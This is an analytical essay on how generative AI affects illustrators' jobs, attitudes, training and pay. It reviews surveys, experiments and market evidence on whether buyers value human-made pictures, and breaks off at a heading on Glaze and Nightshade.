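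Four painters, three of them professionals, had left the study by 2024. If all four had scored 1 in 2025, the average would still have been about 6, so departures can't explain the change in attitude. They could affect the comparison between professionals and hobbyists, though. In 2025 the professionals rated AI at nearly 8 and the hobbyists at about 6, and the professionals were also less worried about falling demand. Meng and colleagues base that comparison on the five professionals and three hobbyists who stayed for all five years, which would exclude any professional who gave up painting for lack of work.

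Professionals have deadlines, so a faster tool helps them directly, while people who paint for pleasure gain little from finishing sooner.

The Chinese painters and the Carnegie Mellon respondents disagree sharply, partly because of how they were recruited. Meng and colleagues recruited their painters in 2021, before most artists had taken sides, and required them to have heard of generative AI. Jiang's network formed after the dispute began. The two groups' working arrangements also differ, since most of the Chinese professionals had employers, while many of the Americans and Europeans sell directly to clients.

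A high score also doesn't mean that a painter chose freely. Peer influence often drove what the researchers call "reluctant adoption", as painters saw colleagues working faster and followed them. An artist can come to like a tool that she first took up out of fear of falling behind, and the scores can't distinguish this from giving in to pressure.

### Beginners' jobs and how they learn

Artists usually begin with simple work. In animation and games, juniors paint backgrounds, draw props, clean up other people's drawings, or help with storyboards, the rough sketches that plan a film shot by shot. Freelancers start with small jobs for small clients. These tasks are the easiest to hand to a generator, because mistakes do little harm and the picture only has to be adequate. Vimpari and colleagues reviewed press articles from 2022 and found that junior designers were already among those expected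 to lose work.

The statistical evidence fits this expectation but isn't specific to artists. The American payroll study that found fewer jobs for workers aged 22 to 25 covered many occupations. Azmi reports that the economist Calvin Cheng found that workers aged 25 to 34 in Malaysia were more likely to lose their jobs the more exposed their occupation was to AI. Degree-holders in highly exposed occupations, which include multimedia design and advertising, had a 78% higher rate of job loss.

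Malaysian government data also show 1,087 job losses for every 1,000 workers in the creative sector between 2022 and 2025, by far the highest rate among the occupations compared. The figure can exceed 1,000 because one person can lose more than one job. It also includes advertising, marketing and public relations staff, and partly reflects how often people in these trades change jobs. None of these figures separates storyboards or background painting from other work.

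One study of Upwork found larger losses of image work among freelancers with higher past earnings, but its data don't include people who never got a first job. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that younger artists were giving up because they saw no future in art. This account is secondhand, but a survey of professionals would miss the people it describes.

Losing these jobs also matters to studios, because simple work pays for training. Suppose a studio pays a junior £24,000 a year. In her first year she is slow, but her backgrounds and props save the studio from paying someone else to make them. If a generator makes them almost for free, she has to practise on pictures that the studio doesn't need. In this example she learns equally fast either way:

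| Year | Her wage | Value of her work if she does the simple jobs | Value of her work if a generator does them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £24,000 | £18,000 | £10,000 |
| 2 | £24,000 | £25,000 | £20,000 |
| 3 | £24,000 | £32,000 | £32,000 |
| Studio's gain or loss after three years | | £3,000 gain | £10,000 loss |

Without the generator, the studio recovers its costs during her third year, but with it, she would have to stay at the same wage for about four and a quarter years for the studio to do so. Another studio can offer her £30,000 in her fourth year and skip the cost of training. Each studio therefore does better by hiring experienced artists than by teaching beginners, although they all need someone to teach them. A shortage of experienced artists would eventually raise their pay and make training worthwhile again, but only after several years, because training them takes that long.

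If a beginner with a generator were useful from the first week, a studio might hire more juniors. Like Ain Moses, they would mostly type instructions and choose among the results. Comparing forty versions of a scene trains the eye, but it doesn't teach a beginner why a pose looks wrong or how to draw the scene when none of the versions will do. Ain already knew how to draw when she took the job, but someone who goes straight from school to prompting would have to learn that elsewhere.

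Art schools can do part of this, but the tools change faster than their courses, which last years. Ain studied while the first generators were spreading, and her lecturers said little about them except that students couldn't use them for assignments. She thought the pictures were bad and didn't expect the software to get so far. She still draws, and the Straits Times published a picture of her sketching an illustration for a children's book.

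## Whether artists want the enjoyable parts automated

Maciejewska wanted AI to do the laundry and leave her the art. When researchers ask designers which tasks they would hand to a machine, most similarly say they would keep the designing and give away the chores around it. These preferences don't determine which tasks the tools take over, or whether people enjoy their work less once they use them. The evidence on those two questions is weaker, and some of it comes from organisations with a stake in the answer.

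### Tasks that designers would hand over

Between January and May 2025, Shao, Zope and colleagues asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks (*Future of Work with AI Agents*, 2025). They took the tasks from the US Department of Labor's job descriptions, keeping those that people do on a computer at least monthly. They recruited most of the workers through LinkedIn, Upwork and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research.

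Each worker gave a short spoken interview, then rated only tasks they knew. The researchers asked them to consider whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their job. The workers then rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

The average was above 3 for 46.1% of all tasks, but for only 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. PPC Land's *Workers seek AI automation for low-value repetitive tasks, study finds* gives the shares for other fields: 53.8% in computing, 51.1% in management and 48.4% in business and finance. Four graphic design tasks were among the 20 that workers least wanted to automate. Desktop publishers, whose trade has shrunk so much since 2002, put one of theirs among the 20 they most wanted to give away:

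| Occupation and task | Average wish for automation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Graphic designers: enter information into a computer to create layouts | 1.67 |
| Graphic designers: review final layouts and suggest improvements | 1.71 |
| Graphic designers: prepare illustrations or rough sketches and change them after discussion | 1.71 |
| Graphic designers: create designs, concepts and sample layouts | 1.78 |
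| Desktop publishers: convert files for print or the internet | 4.50 |

These averages come from very few people. An average of 1.71 could come from as few as seven whole-number ratings, and many occupations in the sample have only ten or so workers. By the study's estimates, chance could move an average of seven ratings by about 0.8 points either way. The designers' scores would still be below 3, but their order is not meaningful. Some of the tasks at the bottom of the list of 844 also scored low by chance. The 17.1% figure is more reliable because it covers many tasks, though the field includes editors, reporters and film directors as well as people who make pictures.

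Designers may give a task a low score for reasons other than enjoyment. Entering information to create a layout sounds like a chore, yet it had the lowest score of the four. Across all occupations, workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and tasks where they feared losing their job (−0.22). Both correlations are weak and similar in size, so a designer who wants to keep making layouts may enjoy the work, fear losing her job, or both.

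The interviews show more clearly what people in the trade would accept. One art director wanted help sorting photographs after a shoot and making the work less repetitive, but wanted "No content creation". Another, who commissions anime artists, would use AI to summarise her tasks but not to brainstorm, because she thinks it does that badly. A graphic designer with more than ten years' experience uses AI for research but creates the designs himself.

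### Where artists already use AI

The tools have gone furthest into a part of the job that creative workers say they enjoy most. Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), published in June, reports a survey of nearly 2,000 people in the US, the UK and Japan. They were designers, illustrators, photographers and video makers, along with independent creators who earn money from their own work. Adobe asked about six tasks:

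| Task | Very enjoyable | Needs a great deal of creativity | Use AI for it | AI performs the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 54% | 56% | 83% | 10% |
| Researching references and styles | 42% | 30% | 86% | 13% |
| Reviewing with clients or colleagues | 41% | 27% | 56% | 8% |
| Preparing final files | 36% | 31% | 74% | 9% |
| Revising after feedback | 27% | 24% | 67% | 8% |
| Organising files | 23% | 18% | 65% | 11% |

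Brainstorming ranks first for both enjoyment and creativity, and almost everyone who does it uses AI. Adobe's shorter web article, also called *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), concludes that creative workers don't resist AI on creative or enjoyable tasks. This seems to contradict the Stanford study because Shao and colleagues asked about handing over a whole task, while Adobe counted anyone who gets some help. Only 10% of those who brainstorm let AI perform the task, and 45% use it for some aspects. An illustrator who asks ChatGPT for twenty ideas, rejects them all and thinks of her own would still count as a user in Adobe's table.

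The table also leaves out drawing. Final art took 10 of the 20 hours in the £800 commission, and Sennett's and Pye's arguments about craft are mostly about this part of the work. Adobe's web article also mentions heavy use in design but gives no figures for it. Adobe's finding therefore covers the work before and after the picture, and doesn't show that illustrators welcome a program that draws for them.

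Artists may use AI for brainstorming because they can discard a bad idea, whereas a mistake in a final file may be printed. The low stakes also make brainstorming easy for outsiders. Just over half of the professionals who brainstorm think AI lets people without training do it "a lot". If publishers generate their own final art, illustrators may therefore find it hard to sell ideas instead.

Across the economy, what AI can do seems only weakly related to what workers want automated. Shao and colleagues had 52 AI experts judge how far current systems could automate each task, and those judgements had a correlation of only 0.17 with workers' wishes. They placed nearly a third of all tasks in a "red light" zone, meaning that AI can do them but workers don't want them automated. Ranjit, Swayamdipta and Zhou (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, surveyed workers and developers about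 171 tasks and found that tasks people associate with happiness or a sense of agency may be more exposed to AI. They then used language models to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks, so most of the ratings are the models' estimates of how people feel.

### The undecided middle of Adobe's survey

Adobe sorted its respondents into four groups by their attitudes to AI. "AI Champions" made up 25%, "Enthusiastic Converts" 24% and "Deliberate Skeptics" 10%. The largest group, at 41%, was a "Pragmatic Middle" of people who are open to AI but not convinced. Most of this group use it weekly, and 86% said it had been positive for their work overall, but only 27% were excited about it.

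The web article gives the same 86% figure for all respondents. Both could be right, since the group results allow anything from about 76% to 86% for the whole sample. The article also reports that 38% use AI daily, but the four groups' daily-use rates, weighted by size, average 30%. The 38% may describe only American professionals, whose rates by role range from 34% to 41%.

The sceptics in Adobe's survey, one respondent in ten, are older, and many are graphic designers. Nearly half have worked for ten years or more. They rate brainstorming as creative and enjoyable but make little use of AI for it, and Adobe notes that they resist AI most where their creative investment is highest. So even in this survey, some respondents behave as Shao and colleagues' findings on designers would suggest.

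Illustrators were the most cautious of the four professions. In the US, 42% of illustrators were excited about AI, compared with 54% of graphic designers, and a quarter of illustrators were sceptical or opposed.

Adobe surveyed its own potential customers, and its report describes the middle group as "still reachable". This commercial interest probably influences which questions Adobe asks and which answers it puts in the headline. It doesn't make the percentages false, and some of them are unwelcome to Adobe, such as the low enthusiasm among professionals aged 18 to 24 (39% excited).

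### What happened when artists drew with a generator

An experiment in which researchers decide who gets an AI tool can show how using it affects motivation, which attitude surveys can't do because people who like AI use it more. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment, run in China in August and September 2024 with 219 artists. Each artist made two illustrations for passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. A randomly chosen 168 could use an image generator called Tiamat for the second picture, and the other 51 drew both without AI. The best work won prizes of up to 10,000 yuan. Expert judges, who didn't know which artists had used AI, scored the final pictures and, for the 146 artists with usable video, snapshots taken every 15 minutes.

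Access to the generator cut the time spent on a picture by an average of 24 minutes (0.63 standard deviations). Only 79% of the artists with access used it, so the cut among users was probably closer to 30 minutes. The quality of the finished pictures rose by 0.15 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no change.

The snapshots show why artists using the generator stopped early. Their pictures reached an average score of 53 out of 100 within 15 minutes, a level that took an hour without it. The pictures barely improved after that, and by the one-hour mark, another 15 minutes of work made no measurable difference. Many artists stopped at that point. Without AI, most worked until time ran out, and their pictures kept improving for about two hours.

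Chen and colleagues call this a loss of motivation, but they measured effort, not enjoyment. Their results suggest that the artists cared about quality as much as before. In both conditions, an artist whose picture had improved by 10 points less in the last 15 minutes was about 3 percentage points more likely to stop. The artists applied the same rule to a task in which extra work improved the picture less. Someone who stops after an hour because the picture won't get better may be bored or glad to finish early.

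The paper also reports that 36% of artists produced a worse picture with AI than without, and attributes this to weaker motivation. That share is less alarming than it sounds, because if the generator had made no difference, about half of the second pictures would have been worse than the first by chance. The participants were also mostly beginners, with an average age of 23, and only about a quarter had ever worked full time in art or design. An established illustrator might persist longer, or might have more to lose from a tool that does the part she is good at. Among artists who used the generator, doing well on the first picture hardly predicted doing well on the second (a correlation of 0.13, against 0.43 in the group without AI). Drawing skill counted for less with the generator, which skilled artists probably would not enjoy.

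### Whether experiments with writing apply to drawing

The fullest evidence on satisfaction comes from a study of writing. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026), 285 students each wrote a 1,000-word story without AI and another the next day with ChatGPT 3.5, an early model. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working with ChatGPT. In the first, ChatGPT did everything, and the student could only approve or reject its output and was told not to add ideas. In the second, the student came up with and outlined the story, and ChatGPT wrote and edited it. In the third, the student and ChatGPT worked together throughout.

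The students who could only approve were less satisfied on the second day than the other two groups. Their rating of the process's flexibility fell from 5.10 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale, or 0.39 standard deviations. In essays about the experience, they also expressed less pride in their work, and one wrote of being "far from proud of" it. The three groups didn't differ in how long they took, so keeping control didn't slow students down.

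These effects are modest, and some are uncertain. When Hosanagar and Ahn compared how each group's satisfaction had changed since the first day, the differences were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A language model coded the essays, and the difference in pride narrowly misses significance under a stricter test that accounts for the ten themes checked. All the students wrote without AI first, so practice or fatigue could explain part of any change between days.

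Hosanagar and Ahn warn against applying their numbers beyond a short writing task, although they expect the general lesson to hold for work such as advertising, where people plan before they produce. The first group's situation closely resembles Ain Moses's job at the textbook publisher, and there seems little reason to think that approving a machine's pictures is more satisfying than approving its stories.

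The second group is a poorer guide to what illustrators want. Those students were content to let ChatGPT write the sentences as long as the ideas were theirs, but they had little experience of creative writing and probably hadn't spent years learning to enjoy drafting. The equivalent step for an illustrator is drawing. An illustrator who trained for a decade to ink a line may mind giving that up far more than a student minds giving up drafting, and the experiment can't detect that difference.

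Some experiments measure feelings during design work, but they are small or address a different question. *Evaluating the Impact of Generative AI on Design Outputs* is a good model.

In that 2024 study, 36 designers each made one social media advertisement with DALL-E 2 and another without it, and the researchers recorded their mood and their confidence in their own abilities. A study of 36 people can reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more, which is larger than the 0.39 fall among the students. *Human-AI interaction in the workplace* is a registered plan for an online experiment in which people design a book cover with either ChatGPT or another person. It can show whether working with ChatGPT is duller than working with a person, but not whether it is duller than working alone.

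Designers' own accounts are mixed. In Adobe's *Why creative friction can lead to better outcomes* (2026), which draws on interviews from May 2025, a graphic designer says of posters made with AI, "Oh, I cheated, kinda." Others welcomed help with getting started, and one creative director saw the artist's fingerprint in a well-designed prompt. Adobe notes that its interviewees don't represent the wider workforce. Students at the Politecnico di Milano were less troubled, perhaps because people who are still learning have less of a personal way of working to lose. *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026) reports that 31% felt some loss of ownership or creative agency, and 63% used the tools for speed.

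### Why surveys by toolmakers and critics disagree

DIGIT Lab, a research centre at the University of Exeter, commissioned a survey of 500 British creative professionals that found much more negative views of AI than Adobe's did. The press release, *Four in five designers (81%) say AI dulls creativity*, reports that 63% of writers and journalists agreed and that 78% of all respondents believe AI makes creative work feel "soulless". It also advertises the centre's forthcoming book on creativity and AI.

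The 78% figure depends heavily on wording. According to Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity*, the survey asked whether AI work "often feels homogenised and less likely to connect with audiences" than human work. The question combines two claims and is leading. It is also about the finished work, so a designer could agree and still enjoy using the tools.

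The 81% figure for designers may come from very few people. DIGIT Lab reports that 94% of respondents use AI in some part of their process, but only 52% of designers do. If both figures answer the same question, designers made up at most an eighth of the sample, or about 62 people, and fewer if any other respondents didn't use AI. Even with 62 people, the 81% could be off by ten points either way by chance.

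In the Carnegie Mellon survey, 99% of visual artists disliked generative AI and 17% were positive about the future of their careers. In Adobe's survey, by contrast, 84% of American illustrators and 59% of British ones were optimistic about theirs.

Recruitment explains part of the gap, since the Carnegie Mellon form circulated through an illustrator's own network. Adobe excluded anyone who was not at all familiar with AI, but this probably mattered little. If it excluded one illustrator in ten and none of them were excited, including them would lower the excited share only from 42% to 38%. Adobe's choice of whom to invite may have mattered more.

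Recruitment can't easily explain the whole gap between the Adobe and Carnegie Mellon results. Even if the 58% of Adobe's illustrator group who weren't excited about AI all disliked it, people who disliked AI would have to be about 70 times as likely as others to end up in the Carnegie Mellon survey to produce its 99% result. For the AOI's survey, the corresponding figure was a guess of two or three times.

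The rest of the difference probably comes from the wording of the questions. Adobe asked about "AI", which to a Photoshop user may include removing a lamp post from a photograph, while the Carnegie Mellon researchers asked about generative AI. The adjective also matters. In June, 50% of American creative professionals told Adobe they were excited about AI, but Adobe's job-postings report said 84.8% felt positively about it. Those who were "mostly open" could easily have counted as positive.

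A fair survey of illustrators' attitudes would need a random sample and an invitation that asked about people's working lives without mentioning AI. About 400 respondents would be enough to keep chance error within five percentage points, but all of them would have to be illustrators, not a mix that included video editors and influencers.

A survey of illustrators should include drawing in its list of tasks and let respondents distinguish a tool that helps from one that does the whole job. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) suggests also asking the same workers how pointless a task feels and whether they want it automated. An illustrator may find invoices pointless and inking absorbing, and want to keep the inking even if a client would never notice the difference.

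## Whether buyers still pay for pictures made by people

Generated pictures won't take the whole market, however cheap and good they become, if buyers want pictures made by people and can identify them. Otherwise, illustrators have to compete with generators on price and speed.

The person who pays the illustrator and the person who looks at the picture are often different people. In the earlier example, a publisher saved £725 by generating a cover in-house instead of commissioning one for £800. If the publisher makes £2 on each copy, it would have to sell about 363 extra copies with the illustrator's cover to make up the difference. Readers' dislike of AI affects that decision only if it changes what they buy.

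### The same picture under different labels

Psychologists test how much people value a human maker by showing them the same pictures under different labels. In Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues' *Humans versus AI* (2023), 149 people recruited online rated 30 paintings, each randomly labelled as made by a person or by AI. AI had made all 30, so on average only the labels differed. People liked the "human" paintings slightly more, by 0.17 standard deviations. The gap was larger for how profound a painting seemed (0.47) and largest for how much it would be worth (0.61). Participants rated worth on a five-point scale and spent no money.

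*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,965 people, in which participants valued art less when it was labeled as AI-made. In the first, 119 people rated 28 pictures on seven-point scales. An AI label lowered ratings of how expensive a picture seemed by 0.45 points, but lowered liking by only 0.12. In a later experiment, 789 people valued one painting at an average of $148 when it was labeled as human-made and $112 when it was labeled as AI-made, about a quarter less. They also estimated that the painting took a human 36 hours to make and an AI 18. People seem to use the label to judge skill and effort, and to price the picture accordingly.

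Some of the penalty for pictures labelled as AI-made comes from people seeing both labels side by side. When Horton and colleagues showed each person only one kind of label, people still rated AI-labelled pictures as less expensive and less skilful than unlabelled ones, but differences in ratings such as complexity mostly disappeared. Bookshop customers usually see no label.

Artists who use AI for part of a picture could lose much of the premium too. In the last experiment, people valued a painting described as a collaboration between an artist and an AI about $127 below a human-made one and only $30 above an AI-made one. However, the description gave the AI a large role by presenting it as a program that could imagine and paint by itself, so an illustrator who uses a generator only for colouring might lose less.

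### What happens when people spend their own money

In the survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work. These answers were hypothetical, and experiments with real payments have had different results.

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by a person or by AI, and measured how much money and work they would give to finish reading it. People thought less of the story when it was labelled as AI-written, but they spent as much time on it and offered as much money and work. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

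In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,025 people take part in a small market for simple computer games. Some participants designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, while an AI working alone made others. Buyers named the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a game instead of a plainer version. They bought the game only if a randomly drawn price was below that limit, so they had no reason to misstate it.

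Games designed by AI alone sold for more than games designed by people. In the first study, buyers offered 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for games by amateurs. The AI's games also sold for more than those of 180 people in creative jobs, 70 of them graphic designers. Labels showing who had designed each game made almost no difference. Across the studies, buyers paid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when there were no labels and 6.0 cents more when there were. Buyers who saw a label remembered it correctly for 93% of games, so they weren't ignoring the labels.

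| Study | What people judged | Effect of an AI label on opinion | Effect on money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellaiche and colleagues | Paintings | Slightly lower liking | Much lower worth, no payment |
| Horton and colleagues | Paintings | Lower creativity and skill | A quarter less in one experiment, no payment |
| Abel and Johnson | A short story | Lower ratings | No difference in real offers |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Computer games | Not the main test | No difference in real offers |

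Conlon and Schwardmann's market experiment doesn't establish that buyers won't pay more for human work. The "human" games also contained AI-written code, so buyers were never offered anything handmade. The sums were small, and each game lasted about a minute. From the published figures, I estimate that the experiment could have missed a premium of up to about 7 cents, nearly a fifth of the price of an amateur's game. Conlon and Schwardmann also can't rule out that buyers would pay more if they knew the maker, as many of an illustrator's clients do.

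The best test for illustration would have people place real bids on pictures. Prisse (2026) ran such a test in *The Creativity of AI*, commissioning charcoal animals, logos and watercolour landscapes, generating AI versions with Stable Diffusion, and asking people to bid for both. Heinrich et al. (2026), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered an auction of artworks in which some bidders learn whether a person or an AI made each one.

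### Whether viewers can tell without a label

Most people are only slightly better than chance at spotting AI pictures. In late 2024 a popular blog asked readers to judge whether each of 50 pictures was made by AI or a person; 26 were AI-made. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The typical respondent got 30 right, when guessing would have given 25. These readers had chosen to take a test about AI, so they were probably more alert than someone glancing at a book cover. But the AI pictures came from people who make AI art and were probably better than average.

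Respondents were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, even after Chen and colleagues adjusted for how human-made it looked to everyone else. Those who most disliked AI art chose AI pictures as favourites less often than its admirers did, but still 47% of the time. In every group, from the most hostile to the most enthusiastic, at least a third of respondents chose an AI-made favourite and believed a person had made it.

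In another study, *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of pictures, one made by a human and one by DALL-E 2. Viewers preferred the AI pictures on average, although a separate group could pick out the AI picture more often than chance. Both studies used generators that are now years old, and pictures from today's generators are probably harder to spot.

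If people take liking a picture as a sign that a person made it, they will credit generated pictures they like to human artists, and may pay as much for them as for human work, unless someone tells them the pictures were generated.

### Uses where nobody asks who made the picture

A picture on a restaurant menu only has to make the food look good, and pictures on car boot sale flyers or company slides have a similarly limited purpose. In stock libraries, where buyers choose pictures mostly for their suitability, many bought AI pictures even though they were labelled as such.

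Foley (2026), in *AI is killing folk graphic design*, describes generated menus whose "Lovecraftian horrors" put people off eating out. This complaint is about ugly pictures of food and will fade as the pictures improve. Foley is nostalgic for "bad Photoshop", which suggests that many of these menus were home-made before and that few illustrators lost a commission.

### Uses where the maker is part of the product

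Private commissions are the clearest case of people paying for a human maker. *But Can You Draw It Live?* describes a Chinese community whose members order anime-style drawings of characters, often ones they invented, for birthdays or profile pictures. They know about generators but still hire artists because they value the artist's effort and the conversation about the character. They expect artists to oppose AI publicly, and some worry that an artist will feed their character designs into a generator. The evidence comes from 17 interviews with young women who had been involved in disputes over AI, so it can't show how common these buyers are or how much more they pay.

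Children's books are a harder case because parents often can't tell who made the pictures. The summary of Foley's *Is AI destroying the art and magic of children's books?* (2026) describes AI picture books as "everywhere" and some parents as "fighting a losing battle". *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes that Amazon customers can suspect any title because they have no way to verify who made it.

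In *Wonder and Outrage at AI Art Auction*, Herrington (2025) reported both reactions to Christie's first sale devoted to AI art, held that year. The 34 works brought in about $729,000, more than the auction house had predicted. A few wealthy collectors can support such a sale even when thousands of artists oppose it.

### Rules made by publishers and conventions

Games and comics companies have responded fastest, probably because many of their customers draw. Paizo, which publishes the role-playing game Pathfinder, announced in March 2023 that its contracts would require human-made work. That August, fans noticed that an illustrator had used AI on pictures for a Dungeons & Dragons book, and the publisher, Wizards of the Coast, told its artists not to use AI. San Diego Comic-Con's art show used to accept labelled AI pictures that weren't for sale, but it banned AI pictures in January 2026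 after artists complained.

Companies also have a legal reason for such rules. US copyright law doesn't protect a picture made entirely by a program, which is a serious problem for a company that wants to sell its characters on toys and posters.

Trade publishers have had trouble keeping AI pictures off their covers. In 2022 Tor discovered that a stock picture on the cover of Christopher Paolini's *Fractal Noise* was probably AI-generated, but kept it because of production constraints. Bloomsbury said in 2023 that it hadn't known a stock picture on the cover of a Sarah J. Maas paperback was AI-made. Publishers can be stricter about text. Hachette withdrew a horror novel in March 2026 over concerns that AI had helped write it, according to ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026).

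D&AD found that in advertising and branding, most brands and agencies worry about the ethics of AI but have no written rules on it. Whether an illustrator is hired or replaced may therefore depend on one art director's opinion.

Fear of a backlash can protect commissions even if readers wouldn't pay more for a drawn cover. If a scandal over a generated cover would cost the publisher £20,000, commissioning the £800 cover is cheaper on average when the chance of a scandal is above 3.6%, or about one in 28. That protection weakens as generated pictures become harder to recognise, because fewer publishers who use them will be caught.

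### Handmade work in 2025

*The Market for Imperfection*, a newsletter article that draws partly on Creative Boom's interviews, reports that some illustrators and agencies thrived in 2025 and that clients wanted visible brushstrokes, paper textures and uneven lines. The Central Illustration Agency in London signed a Japanese woodblock printmaker, IllustrationX took on a linocut artist, and Spotify used hand-drawn illustration in its end-of-year campaign. Cowan (2026), in *Honest Toil bet its olive oil brand on illustrators*, reports that two founders hired artists for their packaging despite warnings that it would be expensive and hard to manage, and that the decision worked out well.

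These reports show that such clients exist, but are weak evidence about the whole market. Agents sell handmade work, so they have reason to say it is in demand. A magazine for creative people is also more likely to interview a brand that succeeded with illustration than one that tried it and went back to stock pictures. *The Market for Imperfection* itself says making a living as an illustrator became harder in 2025.

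A rough texture is also poor evidence that a person made a picture. The fine-tuned models that the four New York illustrators judged copied texture and shading better than any other feature. A generator can satisfy clients who only want a handmade look, and that fashion may not last. Clients who want an actual printmaker need a way to confirm that they have hired one.

### Whether a premium can support the middle of the profession

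*The Market for Imperfection* predicts that illustrators in the middle of the market will suffer most, because they produce competent work without a memorable style, which image generators can now approximate. Higher earnings at the top would probably not make up for this. Suppose that out of 100 illustrators, ten earn £60,000 a year, sixty earn £25,000 and the rest earn very little. If handmade work becomes fashionable and the top ten earn 20% more, they gain £120,000 between them. If the middle sixty lose 20%, they lose £300,000. Even if the top ten earned 50% more, enough to match that loss, the middle sixty would still have lost 20%.

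The strongest illustrators can draw only so many pictures, so some of the demand could go to other illustrators, depending on what buyers are paying for. A brand that wants any human illustrator can hire somebody less famous when its first choice is busy, but one that wants a particular artist's name may wait, or use a generator for everything else. The labelling experiments with anonymous makers are the most relevant here, and they found that people favoured pictures labelled as human-made but did not pay more for them. The Chinese commission market is more encouraging, since people there pay little-known artists, although those with larger followings generally charge more.

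I think buyers' willingness to pay more for human work will probably keep a smaller profession going, mainly in private commissions, comics, children's books and work for brands that advertise their artists. I doubt it will bring back the ordinary editorial and advertising jobs that support most illustrators in the middle of the profession.

### What a trustworthy label requires

Anybody can put "made by humans" on a picture. HINOKODO offers free icons for this in *Human Made* and asks people to use them "in good faith". Eniko, in *Made By Humans No AI notice / splash screen with cute fox*, forbids using the notice on work that contains generated material and warns that doing so would probably be fraud. Neither scheme checks who uses it. VerifiedHuman says it certifies human creativity, "like Fair Trade for coffee", but illustration is harder to audit than coffee farming because illustrators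 usually work alone at home.

A reliable certifier would first have to define "human-made." The Chinese buyers all discourage AI, but they disagree about whether an artist may use it for ideas or trace a generated pose. The certifier would then need evidence of how the artist made the picture, such as dated sketches and layered files, because the finished picture proves little. Even a complete file history isn't conclusive, since an artist can copy a generated picture by hand into a new file.

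Penalties can make up for imperfect checks. Suppose an illustrator who secretly uses a generator saves 12 hours on a cover, worth £480 at £40 an hour. If the certifier checks one cover in twenty and always catches cheating, the penalty must exceed £9,600 to make cheating unprofitable. Losing the label could be enough: if the label adds £100 to each fee and she makes 40 covers a year, a three-year ban costs her £12,000. A ban would not deter her if the label added nothing to her fee.

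The live drawing contests in *But Can You Draw It Live?* work on a similar principle, with stakes usually two or three times the price of a commission. They also show how badly informal checks can go. Of the twenty contests interviewees described, the accuser won ten, eight were cancelled and two were still in progress, so no accused artist had won. The accused may have been guilty, or artists who had won may have been missing from the sample. One accused artist learned only after losing that finishing the drawing by hand wasn't enough to win. Official checks weren't reliable either, since buyers had found suspicious pictures by artists a platform had certified.

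Labelling only the AI pictures would also help sellers who leave the label off their AI pictures. Research on news warnings, summarised in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), found that when only some items carry a warning, people trust the unlabelled ones more. A "human-made" label could instead make honest artists who can't afford certification look suspicious.

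Without reliable labels, the premium for human-made pictures shrinks as AI pictures multiply. Suppose a buyer would pay £100 for a human-made picture and £40 for an AI one, and identifies each kind correctly 60% of the time. If half the pictures on offer are AI-made, 60% of those she judges human-made are, so she should pay at most £76 for one. If nine in ten are AI-made, only 14% of those she judges human-made are, and she should pay no more than £49. Artists who need £70 to cover their time then leave, which makes the remaining pictures even less likely to be human-made. The economist George Akerlof described the same process in 1970 for used cars, where buyers who can't spot a bad car won't pay the full price of a good one.

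A publisher that commissions an illustrator directly has less need for a "human-made" label, because it discusses the roughs with her and may have worked with her for years. Its readers see only the finished cover, so if the publisher wants them to pay more for a human-made book, it has to persuade them that it checked how the cover was made.

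## How artists refuse, protect their work, bargain and adapt

Illustrators have tried turning down AI work, labeling their pictures "human-made", altering them to mislead generators, going to court, campaigning, joining unions and selling something else. A "human-made" label helps only illustrators whose buyers care who made the picture. Many of these responses protect either an illustrator's income or the drawing itself, but not both, and several work only if a lot of people take part.

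### Refusing AI tools and the clients who want them

Most artists in the Carnegie Mellon survey never use image generators at work, so refusal is already common in part of the trade. Freelancers can refuse more safely than employees, who depend on a single employer.

A freelancer who refuses to use generators loses more income the faster her competitors become. If generators make them 30% faster and competition cuts the fee for the £800 cover in proportion, to £615, an illustrator who still takes 20 hours earns about £31 an hour instead of £40. If her competitors need only 8 hours and the fee falls to £320, she earns £16 an hour. She can probably manage on the first rate but not the second, unless the publisher wants her in particular and keeps paying the old fee.

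Some illustrators think refusal on principle does more harm than good. In *DISCONNECTION*, Senonez (2026) agrees that companies built generators by plundering copyrights, and says he expected the backlash to make them change course. It didn't, and he now asks "what good is winning ethical battles if the market shuts you out?" He imagines publishers asking for a book's pictures in weeks instead of months, so that an illustrator who won't even test the tools can't keep up. He admits this won't happen tomorrow, and in the Carnegie Mellon survey only a third of artists said clients already wanted work sooner.

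Senonez also warns that illustrators have limited time to learn the tools. This part of his argument is weaker, because generators have become much easier to use each year. Much of what people learned about prompting in 2022 is already useless, and someone who starts in 2028 may need only a few weeks to catch up.

Rob Biddulph, the British Book Awards' Illustrator of the Year for 2025, told TechRadar that he doesn't think this is "a fight that artists can afford to walk away from". Biddulph is widely known, so refusal is likely to cost him less than it would cost illustrators who draw anonymous pictures for trade magazines. Senonez's question about who can afford to keep their principles applies mainly to those lesser-known illustrators.

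### Altering pictures with Glaze and Nightshade

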